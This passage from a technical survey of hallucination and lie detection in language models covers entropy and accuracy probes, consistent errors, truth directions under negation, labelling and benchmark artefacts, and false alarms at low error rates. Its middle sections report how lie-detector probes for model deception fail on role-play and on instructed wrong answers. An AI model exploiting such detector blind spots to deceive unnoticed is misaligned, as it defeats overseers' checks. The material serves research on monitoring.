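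Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, many of which call for a yes or no. Answers to these questions have few possible meanings, so their entropy tends to be low. On Llama-2-7B, the probe scored very well even at early layers, probably because recognising a yes-no question was enough.

To test whether the probe was tracking uncertainty and not just the type of question, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. They added the TriviaQA passages that contain the answers, which they normally left out. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty.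 A stricter test would also add irrelevant passages, to check whether extra text alone lowers the estimates.

Semantic entropy probes predict entropy in order to detect wrong answers. When Kossen and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, these probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers about equally well. The average difference ranged from 0.02 in favour of accuracy probes to 0.03 in favour of entropy probes. On datasets absent from training, entropy probes did better than accuracy probes by 0.02 to 0.10. They still did worse than the methods that sample ten answers.

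Kossen and colleagues think entropy transfers better because it is easier to read from hidden states than correctness is. Their finding that probes predicted entropy more accurately than other probes predicted correctness supports this. But their test of transfer was fairly easy, because all four datasets contain factual questions and even the "long" answers were single sentences.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and read the hidden state at the end of the question. The table shows average AUROCs.

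| Dataset | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Here the accuracy probe clearly outperformed the entropy probe on two of the three datasets, so someone with labelled answers to the kind of question they expect has little reason to prefer the entropy probe. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the entropy probe's AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the model, so it is hard to rely on for a new model.

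### Errors the model repeats

All these methods can miss errors that a model makes consistently, because they treat consistency as a sign of correctness. Asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" ten times out of ten, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. EigenScore gave these answers the same low score as ten identical correct answers to another question. Their semantic entropy would be zero, so a probe that predicted semantic entropy accurately would report low uncertainty.

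These errors are common. On 100 TriviaQA questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that three extra samples all agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Those counts are small, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

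Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on each type of error separately, counting an error as consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a consistent error, since its samples all agree. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more across samples than these errors do.

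Accuracy probes also did worse on consistent errors, but still scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on science questions and tested on trivia or the reverse. Hidden states therefore contain some evidence of these errors that sampling misses. However, the probes had an advantage because all the errors in their training data were consistent. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored 0.77 to 0.92.

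A second model can help too, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues trained another probe on a second model's hidden states as it read the answer. Combining the two probes' scores raised the AUROC on consistent errors in every setting they tested.

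Phillips and colleagues combined semantic entropy with an accuracy probe. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3 4B's answers had zero entropy, and the probe could separate some of the wrong ones from the right ones. The combination scored 0.910, compared with 0.844 for entropy alone and 0.888 for the probe alone. But on the same dataset, it did slightly worse than entropy alone for the Llama and Mistral models they tested.

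Chen and colleagues try to make the model's answers less consistent when it is overconfident. They noticed some extreme values in the hidden states of the second-to-last layer and suspected that these lead the model to repeat the same answer. Their method, feature clipping, stores the hidden-state vectors of 3,000 recent tokens and sets limits for each vector entry that mark off the highest and lowest 0.2% of its values. During generation, it replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, which can change the model's answers.

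Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by between 0.006 and 0.012. The largest gain for any method was 0.018, for lexical similarity. The published examples are also less encouraging than they first appear. In one, all ten of LLaMA-7B's answers name Freddie Mercury as the singer on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky". After clipping, one of the ten names the real singer, Clare Torry, but EigenScore still misses the error. In two others, clipping produces enough disagreement for EigenScore to flag the answer, but the original answers were reasonable. One named California as a top wine-producing state, where the reference answer was "Washington". The other named Edward Kenway as the player's character in *Assassin's Creed 4*, where the reference answer was "third-person perspective".

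### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model might learn to recognise its repeated errors if it trained on enough examples of them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They trained both the models and a linear layer that outputs the prediction, so the study doesn't directly test probes on an unchanged model.

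Multiple-choice questions make it easy to separate accuracy from consistency. Accuracy here is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. If it gives 95% to a wrong option, its consistency is high and its accuracy is at most 5%.

After training, the models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with their accuracy on topics held out from training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence they stated in words before training. But whether confidence correlated more with accuracy or with consistency depended on how close the questions were to the training data. For one model tested on new types of arithmetic similar to those it had trained on, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on new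 medical topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. In the medical test, it was highly confident on many questions where it consistently chose the wrong option.

Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which is of little use for unfamiliar ones, but that they can use how concentrated their own answers are for any question. That would fit Kossen and colleagues' finding that entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes.

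Yax and colleagues go further and suggest that consistent errors may be undetectable from a model's internal activations, because a model trained on text containing mistakes can produce the same internal signal for a false answer as for a true one. Tan and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this claim, since their accuracy probes detected some consistent errors on a dataset not used to train the probes. But those probes read the finished answer, and moving from science questions to trivia is a smaller change than moving from arithmetic to medicine.

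## Why detectors fail and what benchmark scores measure

### Negation

Probes can fail on negated statements, even though negation is a much smaller change than a new topic. SAPLMA's training statements contain very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They rebuilt SAPLMA on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, tried three layers near the output, and kept the best of ten probes for each test.

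| Test statements | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Science facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated science facts | Other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated science facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so these probes did worse than random guessing. A probe that gave the same output with or without the "not" would have scored about 18%. These probes scored higher, so negation did change their outputs, but not enough. The last row is perhaps more worrying, because those probes had been trained on the same science facts without negation and on 550 negated sentences about companies.

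Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They also think that adding more negations wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about economics or ethics. The true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would do as well as one that detected truth. Sets of popular misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, can separate truth from common belief, but separating truth from scientific acceptance is much harder because most labels are based on what scientists accept.

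Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the outputs to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe can reach a perfect score of zero by giving 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one, whichever is true. Probes at two of the three layers came close to this, averaging 0.97 and 0.99 on plain sentences and 0.04 and 0.01 on negated ones. Accuracy was 50% to 57%, even after a normalisation step meant to hide which sentences contained a negation.

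### How far the repair reaches

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a geometric explanation. In the models they studied, true and false statements separate along two directions. True statements lie on the same side along the first, general direction whether or not they contain a negation. The second direction is polarity-sensitive, so the true and false sides swap for negated statements.

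Suppose a true plain statement has coordinates (1, 1.5) on these two directions and a false one has (−1, −1.5). A probe trained on plain statements can add the coordinates, which gives 2.5 for true and −2.5 for false. Negation flips the sign of the second coordinate, so a true negated statement is at (1, −1.5) and a false one at (−1, 1.5). The sums are then −0.5 and 0.5, and the probe gets both wrong. Training on both kinds of statement favours the first coordinate, which separates true from false in both.

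Their method is called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps. TTPD first centres the hidden states by subtracting their mean. It then uses least squares to find the direction that best predicts truth across plain and negated statements, and logistic regression to find the direction that best predicts whether a statement contains a negation. A small final classifier uses only a hidden state's position along these two directions.

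TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also report about 94% on 52 scenarios in which a model lies after some preliminary context. The Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 79% for ordinary logistic regression on the same scenarios. So the repair works for negation and carries over to some quite different material. A reply to a reader under that summary conceded that the general direction could itself be a mixture of other features, and that many more kinds of test were necessary. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, have since found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that simply instructing the model to judge correctness changes them.

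*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) provides a harsher test, using datasets in which the true answer lacks some property that usually accompanies truth. In one dataset, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, earlier examples reward wrong answers, making a wrong answer the more likely continuation. The researchers also told models to play characters such as flat-earthers, then placed a true and a false answer after the same instruction.

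The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes are logistic regressions trained on plain and negated statements, so they approximate TTPD.

| Probe | Role-play | Wrong answer more likely | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructed wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

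An AUROC of 0.07 means the probe nearly always rated the obedient answer as the truer one. The third probe fixes this because its training data includes questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer. Its perfect scores are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, but its better result on role-play is evidence that obedience had distorted the other probes' scores. The researchers expect that more such confusions remain. A different probe, tested on Gemma 4, scored almost perfectly on all their tests of this kind but only 0.17 on role-play.

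These tests cover only lying, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly when it plays no role. They don't show how the third probe would handle the model's unintentional errors. But a hallucination detector trained on simple statements could confuse obedience with truth in the same way.

### Labels and answer length

A detector's score also depends on how the answers were labeled. Many studies of question answering use ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequence an answer shares with a reference answer, and label the answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. A correct answer with a long explanation can easily score below that threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently did, whether or not they were correct.

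That paper's alternative to ROUGE-L is to have GPT-4o mini judge each answer against the reference. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o mini labelled as hallucinations. Both methods caught 96% of the real errors. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the 40% and 74% figures don't describe ordinary answers.

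Changing the labels changed the ranking of the detectors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three question-answering datasets, for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters prompted without example answers.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
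| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Effective rank, like EigenScore, measures how many directions a set of hidden states occupies. On Llama, both scored better than semantic entropy under ROUGE-L and clearly worse under the judge. The largest single fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669 on the same answers.

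Length seems to explain much of this. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. When the prompt included five example answers and the judge supplied the labels, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Average length did about as well as EigenScore and nearly as well as semantic entropy. Under ROUGE-L labels, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised a measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

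The study didn't include any probe trained on true and false labels. Such a probe could do even worse out of distribution if its training labels were based on word overlap, because training would reward it for relying on length.

### Answers that come with the benchmark

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that some benchmarks reveal the answer. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on eleven other models. They report that in four of the datasets the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so detectors could pick up differences in wording. To measure this, they used a text-only control that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using hidden states.

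| Method, Llama 3.3 70B | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA-style probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The method labelled SAPLMA in *PARALLAX* is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the last token, not Azaria and Mitchell's network with three hidden layers. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, uses the changes in hidden states between four upper layers. They trained both methods separately on each dataset, so 0.91 is an in-distribution score. DRIFT scored 0.52 when they trained it on HaluBench and tested it on RAGTruth.

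The control's score of 0.98 on HaluEval is weaker evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than it looks, because the control has access to the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when the model wrote its own answers is better evidence. But the flaw doesn't inflate every method's score, since the SAPLMA-style probe got only 0.54 with the supposed giveaway in the prompt.

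*PARALLAX* also reports some important results inconsistently. The text gives every method a score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78, the latter for a method based on how much hidden states vary between samples. The text-only control on HaluBench scores about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the table. If the table is right, wording alone achieves about two-thirds of the best probes' gain over chance, which makes their 0.91 much less impressive. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

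RAGTruth comes with answers written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models. None of these is among the twelve models Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, yet they describe both RAGTruth and HaluBench as tests in which the model responds freely. It is less clear who wrote HaluBench's answers, but the tested models probably didn't. *PARALLAX* lists one fixed set of 500 answers, exactly half of them hallucinated, and twelve models answering for themselves would be unlikely to make the same errors.

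If the tested models didn't write the answers, these scores measure how well a model's hidden states reveal faults in text from another source. That is a reasonable test for a probe that reads a finished answer, but a poor one for INSIDE, which measures how much a model's own sampled answers differ. If Llama 3.3 consistently answered a question correctly where Llama 2 had made something up, INSIDE would rightly report low uncertainty and be marked wrong. Its score of 0.50 on HaluBench is therefore weak evidence against the method, and the same goes for semantic entropy probes.

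Probes can work on RAGTruth, despite the near-chance results in *PARALLAX*. *PARALLAX* used 400 training answers, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 and reached 0.88 to 0.89. They also found that averaging hidden states over the answer beat reading a single token near its end by at least 0.10, which may explain part of the SAPLMA-style probe's failure. DRIFT averages over the answer, but it gives its classifier 49,164 numbers per example, far more than the number of training examples. With default settings, one of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes fitted its training data almost perfectly but reached only 0.80 on the test set. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers first, or penalising large weights more heavily, closed most of the gap.

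Sample size is another problem. An 80/20 split of 500 answers leaves about 100 for testing, of which about 31 are hallucinated. With so few examples, a detector no better than chance could easily score between 0.38 and 0.62.

### Whose knowledge a probe reads

Azaria and Mitchell argued for probes because a model may hold evidence of its own mistake. Rathmayr and colleagues' grounding probes work without that evidence. They use the hidden states of an observer model, which can't record whether the model that wrote the answer was guessing. This hardly matters for detecting claims that a source document doesn't support, since the observer processes both the document and the answer.

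The result is harder to extend to false statements in general. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on whether short answers, given without a document, were correct. Those probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, despite having many more training examples. They also used different layers and lower numerical precision, so the training data may not be the only reason for the low scores. Even the main probes lost accuracy on other material when the detection task stayed the same. On HaluEval, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

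A probe on answers from several models can also score higher by recognising which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9% of its RAGTruth answers and Mistral in 56%, so a detector that only recognised Mistral's style would do better than chance. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 on all answers, but it averaged 0.857 when Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's answers separately. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the 0.894 slightly, to 0.881.

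Probing the hidden states of the model that wrote the text has a different problem, because one model can write as many different characters. von Klinski and colleagues found that several published lie detectors seemed to work on role-play as long as true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character. One detector, which probes the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", scored 0.90 in that setup but 0.33 when true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction. It had apparently relied on something other than truth, possibly whether the answer suited the character.

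A probe that accurately predicts whether statements are true may not be detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he acts on his own predictions. By the same reasoning, a pattern in the hidden states would count as a belief only if the model used it.

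### Rare errors

A detector that passes all these tests may still raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. The share of its flags that are right (the precision) is

precision = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

where r is the share of answers that are hallucinated, c the share of hallucinations caught, and f the share of correct answers wrongly flagged. Researchers often combine precision with c in a single number, F1 = 2 × precision × c / (precision + c). The table shows precision and F1 for a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and clears 80% of correct answers.

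| Answers hallucinated | Flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 68% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.07 |

The rate in the first row is close to RAGTruth's overall rate, at which the best grounding probe had an F1 of 0.763. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, about 10% of which contained hallucinations. The lower rate alone would produce most of that fall. The rest is probably because the probe ranked these answers less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures are rough, because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 answers contained hallucinations.

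Averaging the probe's score with that of a separate text-only detector raised F1 on these two writers to between 0.56 and 0.58. A stricter threshold would also cut false alarms but miss more errors. When 10% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that catches 80% of them must wrongly flag no more than 9% of the correct answers for half of its flags to be right. When 1% are hallucinated, the limit is 0.8%.
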